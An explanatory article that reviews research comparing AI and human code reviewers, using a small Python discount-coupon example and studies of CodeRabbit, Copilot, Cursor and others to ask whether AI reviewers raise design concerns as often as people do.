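# Do AI code reviewers raise the design concerns that human reviewers raise?

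## What reviewers comment on and how AI reviewers work

In code review, someone other than the author reads a proposed code change, usually before it becomes part of the shared codebase. Reviewers look for bugs and judge whether other programmers will be able to understand the code and build on it. Many software teams now also use AI reviewers, which are tools built on a language model that read a change and post comments on it. CodeRabbit, the most installed code review app on GitHub's marketplace, had more than 200,000 installations in March 2026 (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026, *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*). *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) describes review as a growing bottleneck, because AI coding assistants help people write code faster, which leaves more of it to check.

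How much of that checking an AI reviewer can take over depends on what it comments on. A reviewer may point out that a line will crash, or may raise a design concern, such as that a function has a misleading name, has parameters that are easy to misuse, or belongs in another part of the program. Studies from 2025 and 2026 seem to disagree about whether AI reviewers raise design concerns as human reviewers do, partly because the researchers measured different things.

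In 1976 Michael Fagan of IBM described the code inspection, a formal meeting in which a moderator led a small team through the code with written checklists. Most teams have since moved to a lighter practice, which *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) describes as flexible, tool-based and asynchronous, with a focus on small changes. On GitHub and similar sites, the author submits a change as a pull request, which shows a title, a description and the diff (the lines added and removed). Automated tests usually run at this point, along with linters, programs that check code against fixed rules for style and common mistakes. Reviewers can leave inline comments on particular lines or general comments on the whole pull request. The author revises the code and resubmits it until the reviewers accept the change or the author abandons it.

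### A small pull request with four faults

Suppose that an online shop wants to accept discount codes. A programmer opens a pull request that adds these lines to two existing files:

```python
# emails.py (writes messages to customers)
def check_coupon(order, code, quiet, legacy):
    coupon = find_coupon(code)   # None if the code is unknown
    saved = order.total * coupon.percent / 100
    if not legacy:
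        saved = min(saved, coupon.max_saving)
    order.total = order.total - saved
    save(order)
    if not quiet:
        send(order.customer, f"You saved {saved}")
    return saved

# checkout.py (takes payment)
def pay(order, code):
    check_coupon(order, code, True, False)
    charge(order.customer, order.total)
```

The program works with a valid coupon code, so a test that uses one passes. But `find_coupon` returns `None`, Python's empty value, for a code it cannot find, and the next line then fails. A customer who mistypes the code cannot pay. Two extra lines would add the missing check.

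The name `check_coupon` is misleading because the function also lowers the order's total and saves it. A colleague who calls it to show customers a preview of their discount, and again at payment, will apply the discount twice.

Another design concern is the API, the functions, parameters and return values through which other code uses a component. The call in `checkout.py` ends in `True, False`, and a reader has to open the other file to learn what the two values mean. If someone swaps them, the program still runs, but it ignores the cap on the saving and sends an unwanted e-mail. The function is also in the wrong place. It contains a pricing rule but is stored with the e-mail code, where a programmer who needs the same rule for refunds is unlikely to look for it and may well write it again.

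The missing check is a local defect, which a reader can see and fix in or near the changed lines. The name, the parameters and the location are design-level concerns, which apply even if the code works. They are also harder to identify. A reviewer has to read the function's body and imagine how others will use it to see that the name is misleading, and has to know the rest of the shop's code to say where the function should go.

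### What human reviewers raise

Research on code review usually divides comments differently, into functional and evolvability comments. In *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009) define a functional defect as one that may make the system fail when it runs. An evolvability defect makes the code harder to understand, change or extend, more error-prone, or less compliant with standards. In the discount example, the missing check is a functional defect and the other three faults are evolvability defects, so this division matches the earlier one. The two don't always match, since an unused variable is an evolvability defect that anyone can delete on the spot, and a half-finished feature is a functional defect that can't be fixed by changing a single line.

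Mäntylä observed and recorded nine review meetings at a company that makes engineering design software, which yielded 388 findings. Another 371 came from 23 reviews by students. About 75 percent of all the findings concerned evolvability. Excluding false alarms, the share was 77 percent in the company and 85 percent among the students. These figures are high partly because the programmers had tested their code before review, which removed some functional defects. Mäntylä classed doubtful cases as functional, which lowered the evolvability share. As a check, Lassenius relabelled 95 of the defects and agreed with Mäntylä on 82 percent of them.

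Evolvability defects never crash a program by themselves, but they can slow later work on it. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite two experiments that compared programs with the same functions but different structure. Fixing errors and changing or adding features took 28 to 36 percent longer in the poorly structured versions.

Programmers can ignore comments, however, so a count of comments may be a poor measure of what review changes. In *Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects*, Beller, Bacchelli and colleagues (2014) therefore classified the edits that programmers made to code during review. Of more than 30 open-source projects that claimed to review their code, they found that only two reviewed every change. These were ConQAT, a tool for monitoring code quality, and GROMACS, a molecular simulation package. In over 1,400 edits in these two projects, the ratio of evolvability to functional changes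 was again close to 75:25, with the evolvability share ranging from 69 percent in GROMACS to 81 percent in one of the two ConQAT samples. Edits to explanatory comments in the code made up about 20 percent of the total, and changes to identifiers (the names of variables, functions and classes) about 10 percent. The agreement with the earlier study is impressive given the different languages, teams and working methods, but two projects are a small sample to generalize from.

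Many programmers see finding defects as the main purpose of review, but most review comments are about other things. In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird (2013) studied review at Microsoft by watching 17 developers at work, surveying 165 managers and 873 programmers, and sorting 570 review comments by subject. Finding defects was the top reason for review for 44 percent of both managers and programmers. Only 78 of the comments, or 14 percent, were about defects. Of those, 65 dealt with small errors of logic, such as a wrong condition, and only six raised high-level problems. Another 165 comments, or 29 percent, were about code improvements, such as making code more readable or removing unused code. These percentages look far from 75:25 because the sample also includes comments of other kinds, such as questions and explanations. If only improvements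 and defects are counted, the ratio is 68:32.

The second most frequent category at Microsoft was understanding, which covers questions about what a change did and why, and the answers to them. In the survey, 82 percent of the programmers said that reviewers who know the files give different feedback, which they described as deeper and more conceptual. One respondent contrasted it with "superficial" remarks, such as those about naming. *Leveraging Reviewer Experience in Code Review Comment Generation* (Lin, Thongtanunam and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in a set of GitHub projects, comparing 88 comments by the most experienced reviewers with 88 by the least experienced. The experienced group wrote more about functional defects, missing validation and wrong use of interfaces, and the inexperienced group wrote more about names and layout. A high proportion of evolvability comments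 therefore doesn't prove that a review was good, because some of these comments require knowledge of the system, while reviewers write others when the change is too hard to follow.

### How much of this is design?

In *An Empirical Study of Design Discussions in Code Review* (2018), El Zanaty, Hirao and colleagues read 2,817 comments from 220 reviews in Nova and Neutron, two parts of the OpenStack cloud software. They classed 9 percent of the comments in Nova and 14 percent in Neutron as design-related, and about a third of the reviews contained at least one design comment. These shares are much smaller than the 75 percent figure, which could suggest that human review is mostly about design.

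Much of the gap comes from definitions. El Zanaty (2019), in *An Exploratory Study of Design Discussions that Occur During Peer Code Review*, the thesis that sets out the same research in full, treats design as the organisation of code into parts and the relations between them. It has seven categories:

- unnecessary complexity
- redundant code
- shallow fixes, which leave the same problem standing elsewhere
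- misplaced code
- poor performance
- side effects on other parts of the program
- excessive dependence between modules

The definition of a design concern explicitly excludes naming and documentation. Objecting to the name `check_coupon` would be a readability comment, while asking to move the function out of `emails.py` would be a design comment.

The figures of Mäntylä and Lassenius show how much the choice matters. They divide evolvability defects into three groups. Structure covers the arrangement of the code and the choice of solution. Documentation covers names, explanatory comments and declarations such as `private`, which tell readers how they may use a piece of code. Visual representation means layout, such as indentation and blank lines. Multiplying out their published percentages gives these approximate shares of all genuine defects:

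| What counts as design | Company reviews | Student reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Structure only | 42% | 37% |
| Structure and documentation | 69% | 76% |
| Structure, documentation and layout | 77% | 85% |

Design therefore accounts for four in ten findings from the same meetings on a narrow count, and nearly eight in ten on a broad one. Even the narrow count overstates design concerns, because structure includes minor issues such as unused variables. The students reported many of those, while the professionals more often wanted functionality moved elsewhere.

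A gap remains between 42 percent and OpenStack's 9 to 14 percent, partly because the studies used different denominators. Mäntylä and Lassenius counted only defects, which left out questions and replies, whereas El Zanaty and colleagues classified every comment in a discussion. The categories also differ, but in a way that would raise OpenStack's figure. A "side effect" in the OpenStack scheme can be a change that breaks another part of the program, which Mäntylä and Lassenius would call functional. So a percentage for AI reviewers means little without a human percentage from the same scheme, ideally for the same pull requests.

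El Zanaty traced about two thirds of the design issues in two OpenStack projects (67 percent in Nova, 65 percent in Neutron) to code authors who lacked an overview of the codebase. For instance, they had written something that already existed or fixed a problem in only one place. A reviewer with the same gap in knowledge would probably miss the same issues.

### What an AI reviewer receives and what it posts

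Early comment generators had that gap. CodeReviewer, the model that Lin and colleagues set out to improve in their work on reviewer experience, takes a single hunk (one contiguous block of changed lines) and produces a single comment. It learned from past GitHub reviews, both good and bad. Such a model could flag `True, False` in the discount example, but it cannot find out that the shop already has a file for pricing.

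Current tools collect much more information before they write anything. In their study of CodeRabbit, a well-documented example, Lin and colleagues describe its design. When it reviews a pull request, CodeRabbit works with a copy of the whole repository and builds a graph of how parts of the code depend on one another. It runs more than 25 linters and security scanners and adds their output. It also draws on current and past issues (the team's bug reports and feature requests), the team's settings for particular files, and "learnings", a store of preferences built partly from what developers have told it in earlier reviews. If the change uses an outside library, the tool can look up the documentation on the web.

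General coding agents, which are AI systems that write, run and change code over many steps, can also review code. In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) tested Codex, OpenCode and Claude Code by giving each agent the full repository from before and after the change, together with the pull request's title and description. Teams can also give such agents standing rules in a file such as `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`. One rule might be that all pricing logic belongs in one module. An agent with that rule can find the misplaced discount function by checking the code against it, while an agent without the rule has to infer the team's intentions from the existing code.

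The language model generates its comments from this material. An agent may first read the diff, then open related files or search for other uses of a function before writing its comments. For the discount change, it might open the file that defines `find_coupon`, confirm that the function can return `None`, and propose the two missing lines.

Lin and colleagues tested models that predict from a CodeRabbit comment whether the developer will reject it, so that a tool could filter out the weakest comments. Small models trained on developers' past replies did better than large models that were only given an instruction. Such filters save developers time, but they also affect which subjects come up. If a team has usually turned down suggestions to restructure code, a filter trained on the team's replies will suppress more of them, including some that were right.

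The tool posts the surviving comments on the pull request page. Most criticism of particular code appears as inline comments, where a colleague would write them. Some tools add a general comment that summarises the change, often without judging it. Developers can reply, edit the code or do nothing, and much of the research uses these reactions as data.

Inline comments suit some objections better than others. A comment about a missing check has an obvious line to attach to. The complaint that a function is in the wrong file applies equally to all of its lines, and the complaint that the shop should not have built its own discount system applies to no particular line. Researchers who collect only inline comments, as Lin and colleagues did for CodeRabbit, may therefore undercount the broadest design concerns.

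### Design share, recall and acceptance

Suppose an AI reviewer posts four comments on the discount change. It reports the missing check, objects to the unexplained `True, False`, and suggests rounding the saving to whole cents and logging failed payments. A human reviewer, working separately, points out the missing check, the misleading name and the wrong module. The author adds the check and the rounding and changes nothing else.

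One of the AI reviewer's four comments concerns design (a design share of 25 percent). The AI reviewer raised one of the human reviewer's three concerns (a recall of 33 percent), but neither of the two about design (a design recall of zero). The author acted on two of the AI reviewer's four comments (an acceptance of 50 percent). These figures all describe the same review, and none can be calculated from the others.

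The share of AI comments that concern design depends on how design is defined, as the human studies show, and on how many other comments the tool posts. For example, if one of an AI reviewer's four comments concerns design, its design share is 25 percent. If an update led it to report ten more possible crashes, that share would drop to 7 percent, even with the same number of design comments. The share also doesn't measure whether the comments are correct.

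**Does the AI reviewer raise the same concerns as the human reviewer?** This test measures recall, the share of the human reviewer's comments that the AI also makes, so someone has to decide what counts as a match. Yang and colleagues accepted different wording and a different remedy, but their judges had to quote a passage from the AI review that raised the same concern in the same direction. Human reviewers do not write down everything that is wrong with a change, so an AI comment can be valid without matching any of theirs. Lin and colleagues examined 100 comments from the original CodeReviewer and found that 42 applied to the code but only 20 meant the same as the human comment. A recall test would have counted more than half of the applicable comments as failures. Low recall therefore shows that a tool cannot replace the human reviewer's comments, though its own comments may still be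 useful.

Researchers have measured whether developers act on review comments by reading developers' replies and by checking whether the code changed afterwards. The two methods can give different results for the same comment. Lin and colleagues used replies in their study of CodeRabbit, so their results exclude every comment that nobody answered. For human reviewers, Beller and colleagues found that more than 90 percent of suggestions led to a change in ConQAT, but only 65 percent did in GROMACS.

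Acceptance is also a harder test for design concerns than for local defects. Adding a check to the discount function takes a minute, while moving the function means deciding where pricing belongs and editing every file that uses it. An author may agree with the objection but put off the work, and others abandon the change. Using an automatic classifier of modest accuracy, El Zanaty estimated that authors abandoned 31 percent of Neutron changes with design comments and 22 percent of the rest. In Nova, the figures were 29 and 25 percent. If an author withdraws a pull request because they accept a reviewer's objection to its design, a study that measures acceptance by later edits to the commented lines would record that the comment had no effect.

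## Human and AI comments in 300 open-source projects

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) compares the comments of human and AI reviewers in 300 public GitHub projects. Over 95 percent of the AI comments reported a defect or suggested an improvement to the code. Human comments were more varied, and nearly a third of those on human-written code were attempts to understand it. The improvement category includes many design concerns, so these results don't show that AI reviewers ignore design.

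### Collecting and labelling the comments

Each project had at least 100 stars (GitHub's public bookmarks), at least one closed pull request every month from 2022 to November 2025, and at least 100 pull requests that an AI tool had reviewed. Zhong and colleagues took 278,790 conversations from these projects. Each conversation consists of an inline comment and any replies. AI reviewers started 56 percent of the conversations.

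GitHub marks some accounts as bots but doesn't record which of them use AI, so the researchers checked each bot's website and documentation and found 16 AI reviewers. They counted each reviewer's comments only from the date it became an agent, able to plan a review and interact with the development environment. They took these dates from the vendors' announcements, and GitHub Copilot's was May 19, 2025. The AI comments therefore cover a shorter and later period than the human ones, though none come from models released in 2026. Some comments from human accounts may contain text that a chatbot wrote.

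GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, sorted the first comment of each conversation into one of the nine categories that Bacchelli and Bird used at Microsoft. The Code Improvement category includes structure, maintainability, clarity and style, and the Understanding category includes questions about design decisions. The researchers dropped the 3.6 percent of conversations for which the model rated its confidence as low. To check the model's labels, the first author labelled 383 comments by hand. The two sets of labels agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.85, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

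Labeling errors are probably too rare to explain a result as lopsided as 95 percent. But each comment received only one label, and replies received none. If someone objected to the design in a reply to an AI reviewer's comment, these figures don't include the objection.

Zhong and colleagues also left out comments on the pull request as a whole, because they wanted to trace each comment to specific lines. They therefore probably undercounted the broadest design concerns from both human and AI reviewers.

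### What the 95 percent includes

Code Improvement made up 49 to 55 percent of human comments, depending on whether a person or an AI had written the code. The share was similar for six of the seven AI reviewers that Zhong and colleagues compared, at 49 to 62 percent.

The two groups differed more in their other comments. About 40 percent of AI comments reported defects. Among human comments on human-written code, 31 percent were classed as Understanding and at least 4 percent as Knowledge Transfer (explanations and pointers to existing code). Subtracting these and Code Improvement leaves at most 16 percent for defects, tests and everything else. So AI reviewers devoted a larger share of their comments to defects and a smaller share to questions, but suggested improvements about as often as people did.

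The Code Improvement category includes requests for better structure and for clearer names. If an AI reviewer objected to the name `check_coupon`, the unexplained `True, False` and the function's place in `emails.py`, all of its comments would be in this category. So would the comments of a reviewer that only asked for tidier indentation.

To separate such cases, Zhong and colleagues divided the improvement and defect comments further, using a scheme by the researchers Turzo and Bosu. It has 18 categories, adapted from those of Beller and colleagues, according to *Exploring the Advances in Identifying Useful Code Review Comments* (2023). Three categories come close to design-level concerns. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, a study of how developers respond to AI comments, define them roughly as follows:

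- organization of code: structural changes, such as merging levels of a class hierarchy
- solution approach: a different implementation, such as another algorithm or data structure
- naming convention: new names that comply with conventions

The naming category is narrow. `check_coupon` follows Python's conventions but misleads the reader, so someone applying the definition strictly might put that objection in another category.

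Zhong and colleagues report four small but statistically significant differences at this finer level, none of them in structure, approach or naming. Two are between AI reviews of AI-written code and human reviews of human-written code. Documentation made up 29 percent of improvement comments in the AI reviews, against 18 percent in the human reviews. Validation (checks on input values) made up 10 percent of defect comments in the AI reviews, against 18 percent in the human reviews. The other two differences are between human reviews of AI-written code and human reviews of human-written code. For AI reviews of human-written code, which make up over 99 percent of the AI reviews, the study reports no significant difference from human reviews in any finer category.

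This is fairly good evidence that AI reviewers as a group did comment on design. It doesn't show that they raised the same concerns as people, or equally important ones. Proposals to split a long function and to move all pricing rules out of the e-mail code both count as organization of code, though the second requires much more knowledge of the system. The human and AI comments also came from different conversations, so the study can't measure recall, the share of human reviewers' concerns that AI reviewers also raise.

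Atlassian's *What is Rovo Dev Code Reviews?*, which describes the company's own AI reviewer, categorizes these kinds of comments differently. It puts naming under readability, puts refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does) under maintainability, and counts only comments on broader architectural or structural choices as design. Under that scheme, an AI reviewer could write many Code Improvement comments and still have a design share near zero.

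### Questions as a way of raising design concerns

In one human comment labelled Understanding, the reviewer asked, "Why are we removing the MockTokenCredential in playback?" before making other suggestions. A question like this may be a request for information or a polite objection. If a colleague asked about the discount change, "Why does this save the order?", the author could well take it as a hint that a function called `check_coupon` shouldn't save anything. The comment would probably still count as Understanding, so some human criticism of design is likely to be missing from Code Improvement.

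A second set of labels gives some idea of how often people criticize code by asking about it. GPT-4.1-mini marked whether each comment asked a question, whether it pointed out a weakness and whether it suggested a change. Adding up the published combinations gives these shares for reviews of human-written code:

| What the comment contained | Human reviewers | AI reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| A question, plus a weakness or a suggestion | 22% | 4% |
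| A question only | 21% | too few to report |
| A weakness and a suggestion, no question | 31% | 88% |

About half of the human comments with questions were therefore explicit criticism or advice. The rest only asked something, and the labels don't show how many of those were indirect objections.

Nearly nine in ten AI comments named a problem and proposed a fix without asking a question. That works well for a missing check, where the reviewer can be confident about both the problem and the fix. Design concerns are often less certain, because the code's author may have had a good reason for an odd structure. A human reviewer who is unsure can ask about it, but an AI reviewer that almost never asks has to either call the structure wrong or not mention it, and both can be mistakes.

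Human reviewers asked questions less often when AI had written the code. The share of their comments labelled Understanding was 31 percent for human-written code and 17 percent for AI-written code, while the share that suggested a change without a question or a stated weakness rose from 12 to 33 percent. Perhaps reviewers saw little point in asking a coding agent for its reasons and just told it what to do. However, these figures come from only 6,519 conversations, and the projects may have given agents simpler tasks.

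### Whether authors acted on the comments

Between 85 and 87 percent of the conversations that AI reviewers started ended with the AI's first comment. When people reviewed human-written code, about half of the conversations went through several rounds. This lack of discussion may be most harmful for design concerns, since the reviewer and author often need to agree on what the code is for before they can agree on its structure.

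Code authors can also fix a problem without replying, so Zhong and colleagues checked whether later edits addressed a comment and remained in the merged code. They did in 24.5 percent of conversations where an AI reviewed human-written code and nobody else joined in, and in 47.6 percent of conversations where only people took part. When a person replied to the AI reviewer, the conversation ended there with a related change in 19 percent of cases. Code authors may reply mainly when they disagree, and otherwise make the edit.

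The gap was wider for code suggestions, a GitHub feature that lets a reviewer attach replacement lines for the author to apply directly. AI reviewers attached suggestions in 57 percent of the conversations they started, and human reviewers in 21 percent. Zhong and colleagues counted a suggestion as adopted if a later edit to the same line brought the code closer to the suggestion than to the original and survived in the merged code.

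| Type of suggestion | Human suggestions | Adopted | AI suggestions | Adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Improvement | 20,166 | 59.2% | 53,501 | 16.8% |
| Defect Detection | 616 | 53.7% | 33,019 | 16.7% |
| All types | 25,673 | 56.5% | 88,011 | 16.6% |

AI reviewers made over three times as many suggestions as people did, but developers adopted nearly the same number from each, about 14,600 from AI reviewers and 14,500 from people. Developers also had to deal with some 73,000 AI suggestions that they did not adopt, many of which were wrong. The adoption rate for AI-suggested improvements was no lower than for AI-suggested defect fixes, so developers do not seem to have dismissed AI comments on style and structure in particular.

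However, code suggestions are a poor measure of the larger design concerns. Bouraffa, Pham and Maalej (2025), in *How Do Developers Use Code Suggestions in Pull Request Reviews?*, sorted developers' suggestions into improvements, documentation, code style and fixes. Code style, which included naming, accounted for 17 percent. A reviewer can use a code suggestion to rename a local variable, but moving a function to another file doesn't fit in a few replacement lines, so the adoption rates mostly describe small edits.

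Zhong and colleagues also measured the code before and after 8,985 adopted suggestions. AI suggestions raised cyclomatic complexity (the number of independent paths through a program) by about 0.1 on average, while human suggestions left it almost unchanged. AI suggestions also added 0.22 statements on average, twice as many as human ones. These differences are statistically significant but small. The increase in complexity amounts to roughly one extra branch for every ten adopted AI suggestions.

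The complexity averages may not mean that AI suggestions made the design worse. Adding the missing check to the discount function would also create a new branch, and Defect Detection accounted for 38 percent of AI suggestions but only 2 percent of human ones. The averages combine all types of suggestions, so they cannot distinguish useful checks from needless complexity. The researchers also measured one file at a time, which would not show that a function was in the wrong module.

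Simpler tools had uneven results too. In *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025) studied 16 AI reviewers that run through GitHub Actions, GitHub's built-in automation service. They chose the tools in January 2025 and collected 22,326 comments, 88 percent of them from one tool, ChatGPT-CodeReview. Most of the tools gave the language model only the changed lines and perhaps the pull request's title or description, much less than current agents can read.

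Sun and colleagues found that the tools varied widely in how often their comments led to code changes. Comments were more likely to lead to changes if they were short, contained code, or came from a review that a developer had requested. Tools that commented on individual blocks of changed lines did better than those that commented on whole files or pull requests. Cynthia and colleagues found a similar pattern with newer tools. In their data, an attached code suggestion was the strongest predictor that developers would resolve a comment, and developers were less likely to resolve long and complex comments.

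All of this favours local defects, which a reviewer can usually explain briefly and fix with a few lines of code attached to the comment. Vendors who tune their tools towards such comments may therefore suppress design concerns, as a filter trained on developers' replies can.

Unlike Zhong and colleagues, Sun and colleagues included comments on whole pull requests, but these made up less than 3 percent of their total. The share is low largely because ChatGPT-CodeReview reviews each file as a whole and attaches its comment to the last block of changes. GitHub treats that comment as inline even if it discusses the entire file. An inline comment can therefore raise a broad concern, and the developer has to work out which lines it refers to.

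### Differences between tools and their instructions

To compare vendors, Zhong and colleagues drew 383 comments at random from each of the seven tools with enough data. Defects accounted for 99 percent of the comments from Cursor, an AI code editor with a review feature, but only 20 percent of those from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Cursor's comments were also unusual in that 86 percent pointed out a weakness without proposing a change. An average across AI reviewers therefore depends heavily on which tools the projects installed.

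Cynthia and colleagues found a similar split in 54,713 comments collected in early 2026 from 341 Python projects. They labeled the comments with the model Llama-3.1-70B, whose labels agreed fairly well with human ones (a kappa of 0.74 on a sample of 100). Among the comments that developers had marked as resolved, functional defects made up 88 percent for Cursor and 89 percent for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but 18 percent for Copilot. Copilot's largest category was solution approach, at 22 percent, followed by documentation at 20 percent.

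These shares cover only resolved comments, and developers may have resolved different kinds of comments from different tools. That difference can't explain the whole gap between Cursor and Copilot. Even if all of Copilot's unresolved comments had been about functional defects and none of Cursor's had, the shares would be about 40 percent for Copilot and 59 percent for Cursor.

The mix of comments can also vary within one tool. CodeRabbit labels many of its comments by type, and *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) used those labels to compare CodeRabbit's reviews of code by different coding agents. Suggestions to refactor made up 35 percent of its comments on pull requests by Claude Code, but only about 10 percent each for Copilot and Devin. The agents may have written code with different weaknesses, or worked on different kinds of tasks and projects. Some design subjects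 also come up far more than others. Lin and colleagues sorted CodeRabbit's comments and found 3,619 about the solution approach and five about naming conventions.

Some of the differences between tools probably come from their prompts, the instructions given to the model. Several of the tools that Sun and colleagues studied let a team write its own prompt. Their example for ChatGPT-CodeReview includes an instruction to look for "confusions" in the changed code, which could well produce comments on names and structure. A prompt limited to bugs likely to cause a failure would produce few such comments, even if the same model could recognize a misleading name.

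Vendors also make such choices when they decide what a product is for. According to InfoQ's *Code Quality Content*, GitHub offers a separate service, Code Quality, which looks for maintainability and reliability problems using AI and CodeQL, its code analysis tool. A team that uses only GitHub's ordinary AI reviewer may therefore see fewer comments on these problems than GitHub's tools can produce. Augment Code's *how we built high quality ai code review agent* emphasizes bugs, and a company that judges its reviewer by the number of bugs fixed has little reason to make it comment on names. Augment Code reports that developers fixed 1.03 bugs per pull request after comments from its tool and 0.54 after comments from people. The tool most often commented on correctness bugs, while people's most common type of comment was a "nitpick / meta comment".

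Cursor's 99 percent looks more like a product decision than a limit of the underlying models, since most other tools of the same period used about half of their comments to suggest improvements. Counts of posted comments can't prove this, because they leave out anything a tool detected but didn't post. A better test would be to run the same model on the same pull requests with two prompts, one for bugs and one for design concerns.

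## How developers answer CodeRabbit's comments

CodeRabbit also comments on bugs more than on design, though by a smaller margin than Cursor. Lin and colleagues studied its comments from September 2023 to September 2025 and classed 75.9 percent as functional and 24.1 percent as evolvability comments. The split in human review is nearly the reverse, with 75 percent evolvability comments and 25 percent functional ones. Developers rejected both kinds of CodeRabbit comment about equally often. They were more likely to dismiss a functional comment as wrong, and more likely to reject an evolvability comment because they had written the code that way on purpose or preferred it.

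### Sorting the comments and replies

The study covers 31,073 comments that developers replied to, from 10,191 pull requests in 239 open-source GitHub repositories. CodeRabbit's makers changed its underlying language models during the two years studied, so the results describe the product over time rather than any one model, and none of the models date from 2026.

Two of the researchers started with a sample of 297 comments. They grouped the developers' replies by what the developer decided and why, and a third researcher helped settle disagreements. They also sorted the comments by subject, using categories from earlier research. The two labelled a trial batch of 30 comments separately and agreed well (a kappa of 0.85), so one labelled the rest and the other checked the labels.

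GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, then labelled the other 30,776 comments. On the original 297, its labels agreed fairly well with the researchers' labels for the comment's subject (a kappa of 0.78) and the developer's response (0.74). That is good enough for the large categories, but 297 comments are too few to show whether the model can identify rare subjects such as naming, which it found in only five comments.

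GPT-5.1 sorted the replies into three groups. A comment counted as accepted if the developer agreed with it or intended to act on it, for instance by changing the code or opening a ticket for later. It counted as discussed if the developer tagged another person. Under the prompt, all other replies counted as rejections. By these definitions, developers accepted 36.4 percent of the comments, discussed 7.3 percent and rejected 56.3 percent. The rejection figure is probably too high, because a reply that only asked CodeRabbit whether it was sure would usually count as a rejection.

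### Fewer comments on structure

The largest category was functional defects, meaning missing or incorrect functionality, with 43.3 percent of all comments. Another 17.7 percent concerned validation. Two evolvability categories, solution approach (11.6 percent) and organization of code (7.7 percent), together made up 19 percent of all comments. This is the study's closest measure of the share of comments about design.

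Interface comments made up 4 percent, but most of them shouldn't be counted as design comments. Lin and colleagues define them as comments about problems in how code interacts with a library, a database or another part of the system, and classify them as functional. A comment that the discount function calls `find_coupon` incorrectly would fit this category. A complaint that `True, False` is easy to misuse is about API design and would fit better under solution approach or organization of code.

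The 19 percent for structure is a little under half of the 42 percent that Mäntylä and Lassenius found in company reviews. The gap for evolvability as a whole is much larger, at 24 percent against 77 percent. Structure accounts for less than half of that gap, and most of the rest comes from documentation, names and layout, which CodeRabbit seldom commented on. CodeRabbit was closer to human reviewers on structure than the reversed ratio suggests.

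CodeRabbit's share of evolvability comments is also well below the share that Zhong and colleagues classed as code improvements, which was 49 to 62 percent for most AI reviewers. Some of this difference may come from how comments were categorized, since a request to add error handling, for example, can count as either an improvement to working code or missing functionality.

The share of functional comments grew by about 0.7 percentage points a month, or 17.5 points over the 25 months. The share of comments on code organization, which ask developers to restructure code, fell by about 0.5 points a month, or more than 12 points in total. These comments made up only 7.7 percent of the whole sample, so they must have been much more common at the start. The share of comments on the solution approach, which propose different ways of solving a problem, showed no trend.

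These are changes in shares, so CodeRabbit may have made as many structural comments as before and reported more bugs. The test weights every month equally, including any early months with few comments. The mix of projects may also have changed as more teams installed the tool.

### Why developers rejected comments

Lin and colleagues divided the rejections into two groups. In 58 percent, the developer dismissed the comment as invalid, because the problem didn't exist, someone had already dealt with it, or it was outside the scope of the pull request. In the other 42 percent, the suggestion was technically valid but conflicted with the developer's intentions or preferences. The balance between these groups depended on the type of comment:

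| Type of comment | Comments | Accepted | Rejected as invalid | Rejected over intent or preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All functional | 23,581 | 36.5% | 35.1% | 21.1% |
| Interface | 1,230 | 33.6% | 40.8% | 17.0% |
| All evolvability | 7,492 | 35.8% | 25.1% | 31.6% |
| Solution approach | 3,619 | 32.0% | 24.6% | 34.7% |
| Organization of code | 2,383 | 38.7% | 23.5% | 30.7% |

Developers who replied rejected functional and evolvability comments at nearly the same rate, 56.2 percent and 56.7 percent respectively. They rejected suggestions for a different approach somewhat more often than the rest.

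One rejected comment concerned a function that fetches the officials for a German polling district from a server. CodeRabbit pointed out that the function did nothing if the request failed, and proposed code to log the error and pass it on. The developer replied, "No error handling intended during this prototype phase." CodeRabbit was right, and the developer didn't dispute it, but the team wanted to build something simple quickly and had accepted the weakness for the time being.

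Lin and colleagues call this an intended design trade-off, where the developer knowingly chose an imperfect solution. Typical cases were prototypes, temporary workarounds and simplified stand-ins for use in tests. These trade-offs accounted for 23.7 percent of all rejections. The category also includes comments that aren't about design, and the polling example is arguably about a missing function. The published percentages imply that about two thirds of the comments rejected over intent or preference were functional, because CodeRabbit made many more functional comments overall.

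Personal preference accounted for another 18.3 percent of rejections. In a project that calculates public holidays, CodeRabbit suggested condensing a series of similar test lines into a loop. The developer answered, "I'd argue that the existing implementation is still human-readable." Both versions are valid, and a human reviewer who suggested the loop might have received the same answer.

A reviewer often can't tell from the code why a programmer made a trade-off. Suppose CodeRabbit suggested moving the discount function out of `emails.py`, and the programmer replied that the shop would replace its whole coupon system next month. The suggestion would make sense based on the repository alone, but a colleague who knew about the plan probably wouldn't have made it.

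False positives, in which CodeRabbit reported a problem that didn't exist, were the most common reason for rejection, at 43.3 percent. Lin and colleagues attributed 43 percent of these to misreading the code under review, another 43 percent to a poor understanding of the system's overall design and behaviour, and 10 percent to overlooking code in other files. In one case, CodeRabbit warned that a page would keep requesting data forever, and the developer explained that the server decides when to stop. Missing this wider context also makes it harder to judge where code belongs or whether an interface suits the code that uses it.

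Some of the comments classed as invalid may have been correct. About 10 percent of rejections were for suggestions outside the scope of the pull request, which is a natural reply to a design concern that would require changes across the program. GPT-5.1 classified the reason for each rejection from the comment and the reply, with no separate check of the code. A "false positive" in this study is therefore a comment that the developer said was mistaken, and developers can be wrong about their own code.

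Cynthia and colleagues seem to report the opposite balance for Copilot, Cursor and Codex. They analyzed 470 unresolved comments that the pull request's author had replied to. The developer defended an intentional design decision in 112 cases and called the suggestion incorrect in only 67. But in 37 of the 112, the developer replied that the program was already behaving as intended, and Lin and colleagues would probably have counted those comments as false positives.

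A rough conversion to Lin and colleagues' categories would move those 37 replies, count 19 replies about acceptable trade-offs as cases of intent, and count 12 about problems already fixed as invalid comments. This gives 94 replies about intent or preference and 116 about invalid comments. That ratio of 45:55 is close to the 42:58 for CodeRabbit, so the two studies agree more than they appear to from their headline categories.

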